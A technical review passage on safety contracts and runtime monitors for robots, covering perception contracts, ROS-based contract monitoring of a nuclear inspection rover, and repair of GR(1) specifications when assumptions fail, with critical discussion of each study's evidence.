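A perception contract maps the true state to the possible estimates. A robot in flight needs the reverse, because it has an estimate and must work out what the true value could be. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (Sun, Yang and Mitra, 2023) trains a small neural network that takes the robot's state and the estimate and outputs an ellipsoid that should contain the true value with high probability. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss the true value, and also large ones, since a large enough ellipsoid would always contain it.

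They tested it on a real quadcopter that had to find a landing pad and switch off its motors inside a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high. The training data were 5,000 camera measurements, and a laboratory motion-capture system supplied the true positions. If the ellipsoid was small enough to fit in the box, the quadcopter landed. If not, it flew closer and measured again. It landed safely in all 10 runs. When a negligibly small ellipsoid replaced the learned one, the quadcopter always acted on its first measurement and failed in nine runs.

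This baseline is easy to beat. A quadcopter that always flew closer for a second look might have done almost as well without a contract. The vision system was a standard routine that locates a printed marker, not a neural network, and most of the error arose because the camera images lagged behind the motion-capture data. The study therefore shows that a robot can learn and use an inverse contract, but not that the method works with learned vision.

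Changing that lag gave the most informative result. At the setting used in training, the ellipsoid missed the true position in 0.19% of measurements. (This is hard to reconcile with a test of about 300 measurements, in which a single miss would be 0.33%.) As Sun and colleagues increased the number of images waiting in the camera's buffer from one to five, the miss rate rose to 11.05%. The network had no input indicating the lag, so the quadcopter could not have detected the problem from the network's output.

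### Correcting perception during a drive

*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, September 2026) uses the reverse direction, from an estimate back to the possible states, to change what the controller does. The preimage M⁻¹(*y*) of an estimate *y* is the set of all states *x* for which M(*x*) contains *y*. If the tea robot's camera is accurate to 0.2 m and puts a person at 1.0 m, the preimage is every distance from 0.8 to 1.2 m. The controller then acts as if the riskiest state in the set, here 0.8 m, were the true one. Unlike the switch in SOTER, this method keeps the same controller and changes only its input.

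Miao and colleagues prove that the corrected system stays safe if the true state is always in the set and if any command that is safe in a riskier state is also safe in a less risky one. The second condition is reasonable for a car following another on an otherwise empty road. It may not hold when a third car is close behind, because braking hard for a lead car that is further away than assumed could cause a crash.

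Miao and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator, on a car that had to keep its lane and its distance from the car in front. Three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers made 54 scenarios. Two neural networks, one for vehicles and one for lane markings, supplied the estimates. Instead of inverting a contract mathematically, they trained another network on about 5,000 pairs of estimates and true states to output the set directly.

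| Perception | Safe scenarios out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Perfect (true values from the simulator) | 54 |
| The two networks alone | 9 |
| The two networks with correction | 42 |

The correction made 33 of the 45 unsafe scenarios (73%) safe, and in those 33, driving took an average of 2.8% longer than with perfect perception. The 45 were all the scenarios with fog or rain, and Miao and colleagues had searched for weather in which the networks failed, so the success rate is not an estimate for ordinary driving. The vehicle and lane detectors are also several years old, and newer ones might need less correction.

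Miao and colleagues trace the other 12 failures to moments when the true state was outside the set. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. But with the same networks, roads and weather, one controller was safe in all 15 of its difficult scenarios, another in 12, and the third in only six. The explanation may still be right, since each controller steers the car through different states. If so, an engineer who replaces the controller has to check conformance again, which reduces the benefit of a contract between perception and the controller.

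### What a monitor can check without ground truth

Checking conformance means comparing an estimate with the true state, but a robot in the field has only the estimate. Miao and colleagues give this as the reason a perception contract cannot serve directly as a runtime monitor. Amazon's planned supervisor has the same difficulty with its limit on position error. Monitors therefore have to use proxies.

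The most direct proxy is the environment. An aircraft could measure the ambient light, calculate the sun's angle, and check that the two values together fall within the region the algorithm found. A minimum brightness would not be enough, because it would also accept the conditions that cause glare. Such a check covers only the variables its designers included, so this one would miss a dirty lens.

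A monitor can also examine the images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors that look for inputs unlike the training data from monitors that try to predict the network's mistakes. It describes unfamiliarity as at best a rough proxy for error, since a network may handle an unfamiliar image well and fail on a familiar one. Predicting mistakes is closer to what the contract requires, but a monitor that does this usually has to learn from data too, so its reliability is also in question.

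Another option is to compare several sources. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020) looks for faults by cross-checking the outputs of different perception modules. This works when the modules fail independently, but fog can mislead two camera-based modules in the same way. *Certified Control* (2021) argues that a monitor with its own vision system cannot catch the real dangers, avoid needless interventions and still be simple enough to verify, because telling real dangers from harmless situations takes sophisticated perception.

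In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) estimate the probability that a proof's assumptions hold, rather than guarantee that they do. They give each assumption its own monitor, such as one that checks whether recent observations fit the equations of motion, and multiply the resulting confidences. They measured how often a randomly chosen safe case received a higher score than an unsafe one, where guessing would give 50%. In a simulated car that must climb a hill, the two monitors scored 70% and 67% separately and 78% when multiplied. For an underwater vehicle following a pipeline, they scored 80% and 66% separately and 82% when multiplied. These results make the combined confidence useful as a warning, but far from a guarantee. Multiplying also treats the assumptions as independent, which they aren't if one cause, such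 as murky water, can break both.

A monitor does not need ground truth if it accepts only estimates that would be harmless even if wrong. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) derives such a monitor for an aircraft that follows the centre line of a taxiway. It uses only the controller and the aircraft's motion, not the perception network, to compute which sequences of estimates keep the aircraft on the taxiway regardless of its true position. In the paper's coarsest model, the monitor aborts if one estimate makes the aircraft turn right from the centre line and the next does not make it turn left.

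The guarantee is strong because it depends only on the models of the controller and the aircraft, not on the accuracy of the network. But an alarm does not mean the network made a mistake. Păsăreanu and colleagues calculated that the probability of an alarm approaches 1 as the run gets longer, though more slowly for a more accurate network. An aircraft can stop and wait for help on the taxiway, but not when it is about to land.

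### When conditions change

The bounds on perception error all come from past data, and several of the newer ones use conformal prediction. In the simplest version, an engineer records 99 errors and takes the 95th smallest as the bound. The next error will be within that bound with at least 95% probability. This holds for any network and any error distribution, as long as the 99 recorded errors and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely.

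Even in unchanged conditions, this guarantee applies only to average conformance. If one landing in ten meets glare, a contract that fails on all of those landings and holds on all others still has 90% conformance, but it gives no protection in glare.

The guarantee no longer holds if conditions change. Li and colleagues state that their results are meaningful only if the distribution of samples stays the same in deployment. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) lists common reasons why it changes, including worn hardware, drifting sensors and operators who change their behaviour, and adds that successive measurements from a robot are correlated even without such changes. *SAFECAST* (2026) reports better failure detection under changed conditions after training on deliberately altered examples, but this training extends the range of familiar conditions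 and does not restore the guarantee outside it.

The robot can also cause the change itself. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that new safety margins change how robots move, which changes the data they collect and may invalidate the bound the margins are based on. The same could happen to the corrected car, since it drives differently from the car that gathered the training data.

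Detecting a change in conditions does not show how much less reliable the error bounds have become. In eight prediction tasks outside robotics, *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) found that standard tests detected a shift every time, but their scores had almost no correlation (0.19 at most) with how far the bounds' reliability fell. If the same is true of robots, a monitor that detects unfamiliar conditions can't determine how much wider the controller's error bound should be. The safe response is then a fallback that does not rely on the camera. The landing aircraft would break off its approach and navigate by other instruments, which a small airfield may not have.

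## A nuclear inspection rover: contracts on software components

A working robot may run dozens of programs, including its controller and vision system. They are often written by different people, and each relies on what the others send it. Engineers can write contracts for the other programs too.

Many robots connect their programs through the Robot Operating System (ROS), a collection of libraries and tools that runs on top of an ordinary operating system. Each program is called a node. A node can publish messages on a topic, a named channel that any other node can subscribe to. It can also call a service, which is a request followed by a reply, or start an action, which is a longer task that reports progress and can be cancelled. ROS checks that a message has the right type, such as a number or a piece of text, but not that its value makes sense, so it would accept a radiation reading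 of −1.

### The rover's four contracts

*A Compositional Approach to Verifying Modular Robotic Systems* (Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) describes how to add contracts to robots that already run on ROS. An engineer first reduces the robot's nodes to a smaller model by merging some and leaving out well-tested libraries. Each remaining node gets a contract in the ROS Contract Language (RCL), and a set of rules combines the contracts into properties of the whole robot. The engineer then verifies each node by whatever method suits it, and the VANDA tool generates runtime monitors.

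In the August 2026 version, the example is a simulated wheeled rover that measures radiation at 12 waypoints in a nuclear waste store. The model has four nodes. The Agent, a program of hand-written rules, makes the decisions.

| Node | Assumes | Guarantees | Verified by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Nothing | It outputs exactly one position | Reading the code |
| Navigation | It receives exactly one position | It reports arrival when the estimated position matches the commanded one, and only then | 47 simulated trips |
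| Radiation Sensor | The reading is 0 or more | At a waypoint it has to inspect, it labels the reading green (below 120), orange (120 to 250) or red (250 and above) | A proof by hand |
| Agent | The label is red, orange or green | It gives the right command | Model checking |

These contracts are weaker than the perception contracts for the landing aircraft. The localisation component must output one position, but a position ten metres off satisfies its contract.

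### The Agent's contract

RCL uses first-order logic, which is ordinary logic with "for all" and "there exists". The Agent's contract has three guarantees. In words, they are:

1. If the rover has inspected waypoint *i* and the label is neither red nor orange, go to waypoint *i* + 1, or to the exit if there is no such waypoint.
2. If the rover is at waypoint *i* and has not inspected it, inspect it.
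3. If the label is red or orange, or there are no more waypoints, go to the exit.

The second one, for all positions (*x*, *y*) and all *i*, is

at(x, y) ∧ wayP(x, y) = i ∧ ¬inspected(i) ⇒ command = inspect(i)

where wayP gives the number of the waypoint at a position.

The third formula mistakenly applies to all *i* without tying *i* to the rover's position. There is no waypoint 101, so the formula's condition is true for *i* = 100, and the rover must always go to the exit. At an uninspected waypoint, the second guarantee requires an inspection and the third requires the rover to leave. No program can do both, so the contract as written is inconsistent. Tying *i* to the rover's position would not fully resolve the conflict, because an uninspected waypoint with a red label would still require both commands.

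The English makes the intended meaning clear, and the mistake is easy to fix. But VANDA checks only a contract's grammar, and the composition rules check only how contracts fit together, so neither catches a contract that contradicts itself.

The contract also differs from the rover's requirements. Under the requirements, the rover must keep inspecting unless the level is red, but the contract requires it to return home at orange as well.

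### Combining the contracts

The Agent receives messages from both Navigation and the Radiation Sensor, so Luckcuck and colleagues use their rule for a node with several inputs. The rule has two conditions. Each of the three nodes must satisfy its own contract, and the guarantees of the two senders must together imply the Agent's assumption:

G<sub>nav</sub> ∧ G<sub>sensor</sub> ⇒ A<sub>agent</sub>

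The rule then gives

A<sub>nav</sub> ∧ A<sub>sensor</sub> ⇒ ◇G<sub>agent</sub>

where ◇ stands for "eventually". In words, if there is exactly one estimated position and the radiation reading is not negative, the Agent will eventually do what it guarantees. Localisation discharges the assumption about the position. The only one left for the outside world to satisfy is that the reading is 0 or more.

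The first formula holds "by virtue of our definition of radiationStatus". RCL declares the label as a variable with three possible values, so the Agent's assumption is true whatever the sensor guarantees. In the running robot, however, the label is text and could contain anything.

The operator "eventually" also sets no deadline, so a rover that lingers for an hour after a red reading still satisfies the combined property. Luckcuck and colleagues chose it because they had no precise timing constraints, and they suggest that engineers replace it with specific time limits later.

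### The generated monitor

VANDA turns each guarantee into a formula that a program can test on every message. It writes the implication as an "or", so the Agent's second guarantee becomes

¬at(x, y) ∨ ¬wayP(x, y, i) ∨ inspected(i) ∨ command(inspect, i)

Suppose a message gives the rover's location as waypoint 4, which it has not inspected, and the command is to move on. All four parts are false, so the monitor reports a violation.

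The monitor runs on ROSMonitoring, an existing tool that generates a node to receive the messages and pass them to a separate program, the oracle, which evaluates the formula and returns a verdict. For the rover, the node subscribes to a single topic, Snapshot, whose messages contain the position, waypoint, label, inspection record and command. The Agent runs outside ROS and stores some of this information internally, so Luckcuck and colleagues had to add code that publishes it. The monitor therefore relies on the position the Agent reports.

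The printed formulas for the other two guarantees do not translate them exactly. The formula for the third guarantee omits the case where no waypoints remain, which happens to remove the mistake described above. The formula for the first omits the condition that the rover has already inspected the waypoint, so it seems to flag a rover that correctly stops to inspect a green waypoint.

### What the verification found

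The evidence for the four nodes varies a lot in strength. For Localisation, Luckcuck and colleagues found that the message format can hold only one position at a time, which is all the contract requires.

In the 47 simulated trips, Navigation stopped an average of 21.4 cm from its goal. They conclude that it meets its contract because they had set the tolerance to 25 cm. However, the worst trip ended 43 cm away. (The reported standard deviation of 4 mm can't be right either, since that one trip would push it above 3 cm.)

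The Agent got the most thorough check. Luckcuck and colleagues ran a model checker on the actual program, using properties derived by hand from the contract. One property required the rover to eventually carry out an inspection after reaching a waypoint. They noticed that a program that skipped the inspection at waypoint 4 would still pass, because the inspection at waypoint 5 would count, so they added a version that refers to the Agent's record of what it has inspected.

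They also wrote a second Agent in Dafny, a language with a built-in prover, to show that engineers can swap one node for another that has the same contract. The new Agent gives no commands unless the rover's wheels are ready. The original contract has no such condition, so the replacement doesn't strictly refine it. The tea robot's controller that needed a dry floor had the same problem.

Averaged over 30 runs, the rover took almost the same time with the monitors as without them. In these runs it found dangerous radiation at waypoint 7 and returned to the door. Luckcuck and colleagues report no violations and no tests with planted faults, so the study does not show whether the monitors would catch a violation.

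### A fault blamed on the wrong node

VANDA generates monitors for guarantees only. Luckcuck and colleagues note that these monitors therefore cannot distinguish a violated guarantee from a broken assumption. They explain that this choice saves computing time and that a node's assumptions mostly follow from the already monitored guarantees of the nodes that send it messages.

Suppose an engineer replaces the Radiation Sensor's program with one that publishes the label "error" when the reading is negative. This is sensible, although RCL's declaration doesn't allow for it. Then the hardware fails:

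1. The sensor returns −1, which breaks the Radiation Sensor node's only assumption.
2. The node publishes "error". Its guarantee covers only readings of 0 or more, so its monitor reports nothing.
3. The Agent's program turns back only for red or orange. It has received neither, so it heads for the next waypoint.
4. The Agent's monitor demands the exit command whenever the label is not green. It reports that the Agent has violated its guarantee.

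An engineer who reads this report will look for the bug in the Agent, although the Agent is the only node whose program has been exhaustively model-checked. The Agent has not violated its written contract either, because that contract covers only red and orange.

The original program is worse because it labels every reading below 120 as green, including −1, as the hand proof confirms. No monitor then reports a violation, and the rover continues through a nuclear waste store with a broken radiation sensor.

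So the argument that other nodes' monitors cover the assumptions works only while the assumptions about the outside world hold. The rover has only one such assumption, and checking it would take a single comparison per reading, so it is hard to justify leaving the check out to save computing time. Luckcuck and colleagues list assumption monitors as future work and see no obstacle to adding them. Xiao and colleagues' monitor for software agents already reports the two kinds of failure separately.

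With both kinds of check, a program can trace a fault to its source. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) gives an example with three components. The third must output a value no greater than its first input, which is 2, but it outputs 3. Before blaming it, the algorithm checks its assumptions and finds that its second input is 7, when it should be at most 5. The second component produced that value and had guaranteed at most 3. Its own assumptions hold, so it is at fault. On the rover, the same search would go from the Agent to the Radiation Sensor and end at the negative reading. (A later case, a warehouse robot, uses a scoring rule that assigns blame between components in a similar spirit.)

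Messages on different topics can arrive out of order, which can also mislead a monitor. *ROSMonitoring 2.0* (Ghaffari Saadat, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone whose battery supervisor must publish "warning" when the charge falls below 40%. If the warning reaches the monitor before the reading that caused it, the supervisor appears to have raised a false alarm. This version of the tool holds messages back until it has at least one from every topic, then releases the oldest first. As a result, a topic with no messages delays all the others. The nuclear rover avoids the problem because everything the monitor needs arrives in one message.

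### The Curiosity study

Five of the six people who worked on the nuclear rover had monitored an assumption six years earlier, in *Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell et al., 2020). That paper describes a simulation of NASA's Mars rover with an agent that patrols four waypoints. The agent should skip a waypoint with high radiation and keep the rover's arm and mast closed in strong wind.

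They used Dafny to prove that the agent interprets its surroundings correctly, for example, that the environment counts as "Fine" if wind speed and radiation are both below 5. As on the nuclear rover, a reading of −1 is below the limit. But here a ROSMonitoring monitor also checked, while the rover ran, that both values were positive, so a reading of −1 from a broken sensor would have raised an alarm at its source.

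The check catches impossible values, but not a sensor stuck at 3 in a dust storm. Cardoso and colleagues don't report whether the monitor ever raised an alarm. They did, however, use the proof to decide what to monitor, a step missing from VANDA.

### From reporting to blocking

When one of the nuclear rover's monitors detects a violation, it only publishes an error message, and another node has to react. ROSMonitoring can also filter messages by passing them through the monitor, which withholds those that break a rule.

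Filtering is harder for actions, because dropping a message does not stop a task that is already under way. In November 2026, Paltrinieri and Ferrando extended the tool to handle actions (*ROSMonitoring in Action*). If a request breaks a rule, the monitor sends back a refusal so that the sender does not wait forever. If the task has already started, the monitor sends a cancellation.

The tests used a simulated mobile robot with an arm. Separate software packages control driving and the arm, and neither has information about what the other is doing. The robot may start driving only with its arm folded or in a carrying position, and while it drives, the monitor refuses new requests to move the arm or open the gripper. In one test, the robot was carrying a box on a five-metre trip and received a request to open the gripper after two metres. It dropped the box without the monitor, but kept hold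 of it and drove on when the monitor was running.

The rules leave a gap when the arm starts to unfold just before a driving request arrives. The joints may still read as folded, in which case the monitor accepts the request. Because the monitor blocks only new arm movements, it doesn't stop the one already under way, and the robot drives with its arm extending.

Filtering also takes time because the monitor waits for the oracle's verdict on each message. In a benchmark of very short tasks, filtering made execution a median of about 6.5 times slower across 7,600 settings. It typically added 5 to 17 milliseconds per task, which hardly matters for a drive across a room but could matter for rapid sequences of small actions.

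A monitor is of little use if it runs late, and SOTER's crashes showed the same for safe controllers. In *Monitoring ROS2*, Perez, Mavridou and colleagues (2022) generate C monitors that always finish in predictable time. Engineers write the requirements in restricted English instead of logic. For example, if a drone's motor draws too much current for 10 seconds in strong wind, the current must drop within another 10 seconds. The monitors can only report violations, not prevent them.

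### ECM Contracts: checks before installation

Some failures can be detected before the robot moves, so they need no monitor. *ECM Contracts*, from April 2026, proposes contracts for skills, such as grasping or navigation, that engineers install on a robot like apps. Each skill module declares six kinds of information. The table below gives examples for a grasping module, and its last column shows how many documented failures of each kind the contract checker predicted.

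| Field | Example | Failures predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Positions are in metres, relative to the robot's base | 4 of 14 (ROS 1), 0 of 5 (ROS 2) |
| Behaviour | The gripper is open and the target is within 1 m | 0 of 8 (ROS 1), 3 of 6 (ROS 2) |
| Resources | Sole use of the gripper | 2 of 4 (ROS 2) |
| Permissions | May work within 0.5 m of a person | No documented cases |
| Recovery | After three failures, a human takes over | 0 of 2 (ROS 2) |
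| Version | Needs version 3.0 or later of the arm's driver | 6 of 18 (ROS 1), 5 of 7 (ROS 2) |

A program compares these declarations when someone installs a module, combines it with others or upgrades it. To test this, the researchers took bugs that other people had reported, reconstructed the modules' contracts from their published interfaces, and ran a checker whose rules they had frozen in advance. It predicted 10 of 32 bugs (31%) in ROS 1, the older version of the platform, and 10 of 16 (62%) in ROS 2. The best existing check, among message types, delivery settings and version numbers, reached 19%. (Some bugs belong to more than one field, so the numbers in the table add up to more than these totals.)

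The 32 bugs came from a collection of 221. The researchers reasonably excluded most of the rest because they judged that no such checker could detect them. Some, for example, were build errors or faults inside one module. As a result, the checker predicted under 5% of the whole collection.

The researchers also knew about each bug when they reconstructed the contracts. To guard against bias, they had a software agent derive the relevant fields again without information about the bugs. This removed three of their successes, one of them from a separate set of cases, and lowered the ROS 2 score from 71% to 62%. The checker raised no false alarms on 16 repaired combinations, but the researchers had made these by deleting the mismatch it checks for. It raised one false alarm on six real repaired versions.

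The resource field gave the clearest benefit. When two nodes sent speed commands to a simulated robot, it advanced at most 8 cm in four seconds, compared with at least 37 cm when only one node did. No existing check predicts this conflict. ROS 2 already detects all three behaviour failures in the table. The fields that most resemble a safety contract (behaviour, permissions and recovery) therefore added no measurable benefit.

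Much of what these fields declare can only be checked while the robot runs, such as whether the gripper is open or whether a navigation module is at least 90% confident of its position. The design includes a check for such conditions at each call, but the evaluation covers only the checks made beforehand. The prototype also assumes every declaration is true. A new Radiation Sensor module that published "error" would probably pass an upgrade check, because the topic, the field and its type would have the same names as before.

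## A factory robot that checks its planner's assumptions

In *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications*, Meng and Kress-Gazit (2024) describe a monitor for the planning layer of a factory robot. It checks the plan's assumptions while the robot works, and when one fails, a program writes a new plan. Unlike the nuclear rover's monitors, which check only guarantees, this monitor checks only assumptions. The guarantees don't need monitoring because the algorithm that derives the plan from the contract ensures that the plan meets them as long as the assumptions hold.

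### Generating a plan from a contract

Computer scientists call this synthesis. The algorithm treats the contract as a game in which the environment moves, for example by shifting an obstacle, and the robot responds with one of its skills. The robot wins if it meets its guarantees in every environment that satisfies the assumptions. If the robot has a winning strategy, the contract is realisable and the algorithm outputs such a strategy.

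For unrestricted temporal logic, the computing time can grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Roboticists therefore often use a fragment called GR(1), short for "generalised reactivity of rank 1". A GR(1) contract has the form

init<sub>e</sub> ∧ □safe<sub>e</sub> ∧ □◇live<sub>e</sub> ⇒ init<sub>s</sub> ∧ □safe<sub>s</sub> ∧ □◇live<sub>s</sub>

where *e* marks assumptions about the environment and *s* marks guarantees of the system. Each side describes how things start, what always holds from one step to the next (safety), and what must happen again and again forever (liveness). According to *A multi-paradigm language for reactive synthesis* (2016), the computing time is proportional to *nm*|Σ|², where *n* and *m* count the liveness assumptions and guarantees, and |Σ| is the number of possible states. This is manageable for small problems, but each additional true-or-false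 symbol doubles |Σ|.

Plain logic would let an assumption that fails later excuse an earlier collision, as with the tea robot's near miss. GR(1) synthesis usually prevents this by requiring the system to keep its safety guarantees at least as long as the environment keeps its safety assumptions, as *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) explains.

A robot can also satisfy its contract by making an assumption fail. Suppose it must keep making deliveries as long as a cart keeps leaving a side bay. If the robot parks across the mouth of the bay, the cart can't get out, the assumption fails, and the robot has met its contract without delivering anything. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) rules this out by requiring that the environment can always still meet its liveness assumptions. In *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), Conner, Luzier and colleagues found a related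 problem in contracts that let actions fail and be retried. With one way of describing the retries, some synthesised strategies entered loops from which the robot could never reach its goal. Their software now checks every strategy for such loops before a robot may run it.

### The obstacle in the aisle

Meng and Kress-Gazit's example has four regions: Assembly, Aisle, Walkway and Loading. The robot must get from Assembly to Loading without ever being in the same region as an obstacle, which stands in Walkway. Its only skill, *move₁*, goes through Aisle. The user assumes that the obstacle stays put, which for Walkway means

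□(obstacle_in_walkway → ○ obstacle_in_walkway)

where ○ stands for "at the next step". The synthesised plan is simply to execute *move₁*. But while the robot is still in Assembly, the obstacle moves into Aisle. The program then works as follows:

1. It records a triple. Before, the robot was in Assembly and the obstacle in Walkway. The action was *move₁*. Now the robot is in Assembly and the obstacle in Aisle.
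2. The monitor inserts these values into each safety assumption and asks Z3, an automatic logic solver, whether the result can be true. For the formula above it can't, so the program stops the skill.
3. The program relaxes the assumption by adding an exception. The obstacle stays in Walkway unless exactly this triple occurs.
4. It takes the current situation as the new starting state and attempts synthesis again. This fails because the robot's only route is blocked.
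5. A repair algorithm makes random changes to where existing skills start, pass through or end, until the contract is realisable. It finds *move₂*, which goes through Walkway. A motion planner works out the actual movement, and the program synthesises a new plan.

If the repair algorithm finds nothing, the program gives up and informs the user. It never weakens a guarantee to make the problem easier.

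The new plan depends on the same kind of assumption as the old one. It is safe only if the obstacle stays in Aisle, but the program has just detected it moving. The exception from step 3 doesn't help because it covers only a move out of Walkway, and the obstacle has already left Walkway.

The example also depends on fortunate timing. If the obstacle enters Aisle when the robot is already there, the assumption and the guarantee fail at the same step. The monitor then gives no advance warning, and as Meng and Kress-Gazit acknowledge, no new skill can repair the plan from a state that already breaks a safety rule. An assumption monitor is useful only if the assumption fails some time before the harm occurs.

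### The demonstration on a real robot

Meng and Kress-Gazit tested the method on a Hello Robot Stretch, a wheeled robot with one arm. It had to carry a cup to an assembly table when the cup was full and back to a loading table when it was empty. It could not take an empty cup into the assembly area or a full one into the loading area. During a single run, three assumptions failed:

| Violation | Repair | Time to find new skills |
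|---|---|---|
| A stone moved to the spot where the robot was going to put a block | Put the block where the stone had been | 16 s |
| The cup became empty while the robot was carrying it to assembly | Turn back to the loading table | 10.7 s |
| A cone moved into the robot's path | Drive around it in both directions | 95 s |

Relaxing the assumption took at most half a second each time, and synthesising the new plan took 1.1 to 2.6 seconds. Because the search is random, results vary between runs. In another run, the program took 38 seconds to find a repair for the empty cup, but the repair used one new skill instead of two.

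The robot recovered from all three violations, which shows that the method can work on a physical machine, but one run isn't enough to tell how often it works. The waiting time is also a concern, because the algorithm doesn't check the assumptions while it searches for new skills. If someone moves the cone again during those 95 seconds, the program will still be repairing the plan for the cone's previous position.

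### A language model proposes the repair

The random search becomes impractical as the number of symbols grows. *INPROVF* (Meng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) replaces it with a language model, OpenAI's o1-preview. Before the robot starts, the model writes plain-English descriptions of the symbols and the current strategy. After a violation, it receives these descriptions along with the task, the skills and the failed assumption, and proposes new skills in a fixed format.

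A program then checks the format, and the synthesis tool checks whether the relaxed contract is realisable with the new skills. If it isn't, the tool computes how the environment could stop the robot from meeting the contract. Another program turns the result into a short message, for example that a new skill would take the robot into the cone's region. The model then tries again, for at most five rounds. As in Sha's sorting example, the system accepts an untrusted program's work only if it passes a trusted check.

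Meng and colleagues tested 12 violations in four simulated settings: the factory, a larger version of it, an apartment where a robot does laundry, and an emergency room patrolled by a swarm. They ran each one three times, and 35 of the 36 runs (97%) produced a verified repair. The success rate fell to 56% without the plain-English descriptions and to 72% without the specific feedback.

In the small factory, INPROVF took 92 seconds on average and the older method took 144. In the three larger settings, the older method never finished within the 50-minute limit. When Meng and colleagues removed the limit for one violation, the older method ran for more than five hours and then ran out of memory.

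The times are not directly comparable. INPROVF's 92 seconds exclude about 82 seconds spent writing the descriptions in advance, and the older method ran as unoptimised code on an ordinary processor. This hardly matters in the larger settings, where INPROVF nearly always succeeded and the older method never did. The language model dates from September 2024, so a current one would probably do better.

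The check shows only that the new skills would satisfy the contract if the robot could perform them. Neither check detects a movement the robot cannot carry out unless the contract itself rules it out. In the 2024 version, the motion planner tested whether the robot could carry out its movements.

### Which assumptions a finite run can refute

The monitor checks only safety assumptions, because a single bad step is enough to refute "always". A liveness assumption such as "the obstacle will repeatedly be out of Aisle" could still turn out true or false whatever the monitor has seen. The obstacle may start leaving regularly after standing in Aisle for an hour, or stay there for good after having left a hundred times.

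| Assumption | Can a finite run refute it? | Can a finite run confirm it? |
|---|---|---|
| Always *p* | Yes | No |
| Eventually *p* | No | Yes |
| Repeatedly *p*, forever | No | No |

Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026), in *The Infinite, in Finite Time*, call a finite run definitive if it settles the answer without further observation. No finite run is definitive for "repeatedly *p*". Mixed formulas can be partly checkable. *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (2026) discusses "*p* holds now, and repeatedly from now on", which a monitor can refute if *p* is false at the first step, but not at any later step.

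This matters because it is tempting to fix a failing plan by adding a liveness assumption. Meng and Kress-Gazit describe an earlier method that has the user add the assumption that the obstacle will repeatedly be elsewhere when it blocks Aisle. The robot then waits for the obstacle to leave. If it never leaves, the robot waits forever, and no monitor can detect that the assumption was false.

Adding a deadline solves this problem. "The obstacle leaves Aisle at least once every ten minutes" is a safety assumption, which a monitor can refute after ten minutes. It is also stronger than the original, so it will sometimes fail when the original would have held.

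### What to assume after a failure

One observed failure shows that an assumption was wrong, but not what should replace it. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026), in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation*, warn against generalising too far from a single violation. In the factory, two possible replacements are:

- The obstacle may move at any time, but never into Walkway.
- The obstacle may move anywhere, but only while the robot is in Assembly.

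Both assumptions fit what happened, and under both the robot can reach Loading safely if it has skills for both routes. If the obstacle then moves back into Walkway while the robot is still in Assembly, the second assumption still holds, but an engineer who chose the first has to weaken it again. The robot may then have no safe route, because Walkway is occupied and the obstacle could enter Aisle at any time. In that case the engineer would have to give up the guarantee of reaching Loading, which the second assumption would have preserved.

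Georgescu and colleagues therefore recommend the strongest assumption that allows the observed behaviour. Meng and Kress-Gazit's exception is about as narrow as possible, since it usually specifies the position of every object as well as the current action. As a result, almost any variation counts as a new violation. For example, if the cup becomes empty at the same place but the cone is somewhere else, the program has to stop and relax the assumption again.

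A weaker assumption can also be chosen only because it preserves the guarantees. One of Georgescu and colleagues' examples is a circuit that gives two devices access to a shared data line, on the assumption that nobody ever locks the line. After someone locks it, one possible repair is to assume that the line will repeatedly be unlocked. This preserves every guarantee, but it replaces an assumption that a monitor could refute with one that it can't. Nothing in the observed failure supports the new assumption either.

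Sometimes a guarantee has to go, and logic alone can't determine which. In a standard example, a mine's pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, which it could ignite. The contract assumes that the two never occur together. If they do, the pump can obey only one rule. Most people would rather flood the mine than blow it up, but the formulas contain no such preference. Georgescu and colleagues conclude that a program should keep both options and let a person choose. (In their five case studies, it found repairs that kept all the guarantees.)

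That advice conflicts with a system all three had helped build a year earlier. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025), when an assumption fails, the system pauses the learning agent and relaxes the assumption. If the contract is still unrealisable, the system also weakens the guarantees, without human approval. I think this is hard to justify for a robot near people, and that Meng and Kress-Gazit's rule of giving up and informing the user is safer.

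Engineers can also prepare for failures in advance. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026) proposes computing a strategy for every subset of the assumptions before deployment, then choosing among them based on how the environment behaves. This avoids a long search while the robot waits, but ten assumptions have 1,024 subsets, each of which needs a strategy.

### From positions to symbols

The monitor registers an obstacle only as the symbol "obstacle in Aisle", and a grounding function defines which physical positions that symbol covers. In the demonstration, a motion-capture system with external cameras supplied the positions, and a person at a keyboard told the robot whether the cup was empty. This setup is reasonable for testing the repair method, but it removes most of the difficulty of grounding.

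When a robot relies on its own camera, a wrong symbol can cause a false alarm or a missed violation. If the camera places the cone one region away from its true position, the monitor may report a violation that never happened, and the program will relax a correct assumption. If the camera misses the cone's move, the triple looks normal and the robot drives on. The monitor can't detect this because it checks the assumptions about the obstacle using the same symbols as the plan.

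Even with perfect tracking, the symbols can miss obstacles. The demonstration's grounding assigns an object to a region by its position, regardless of its size, so a wide obstacle centred in Walkway could stick out into Aisle without affecting the symbols. A person who walks in has no symbol, because the contract lists only the robot, cup, block, stone and cone.

### How research papers state their assumptions

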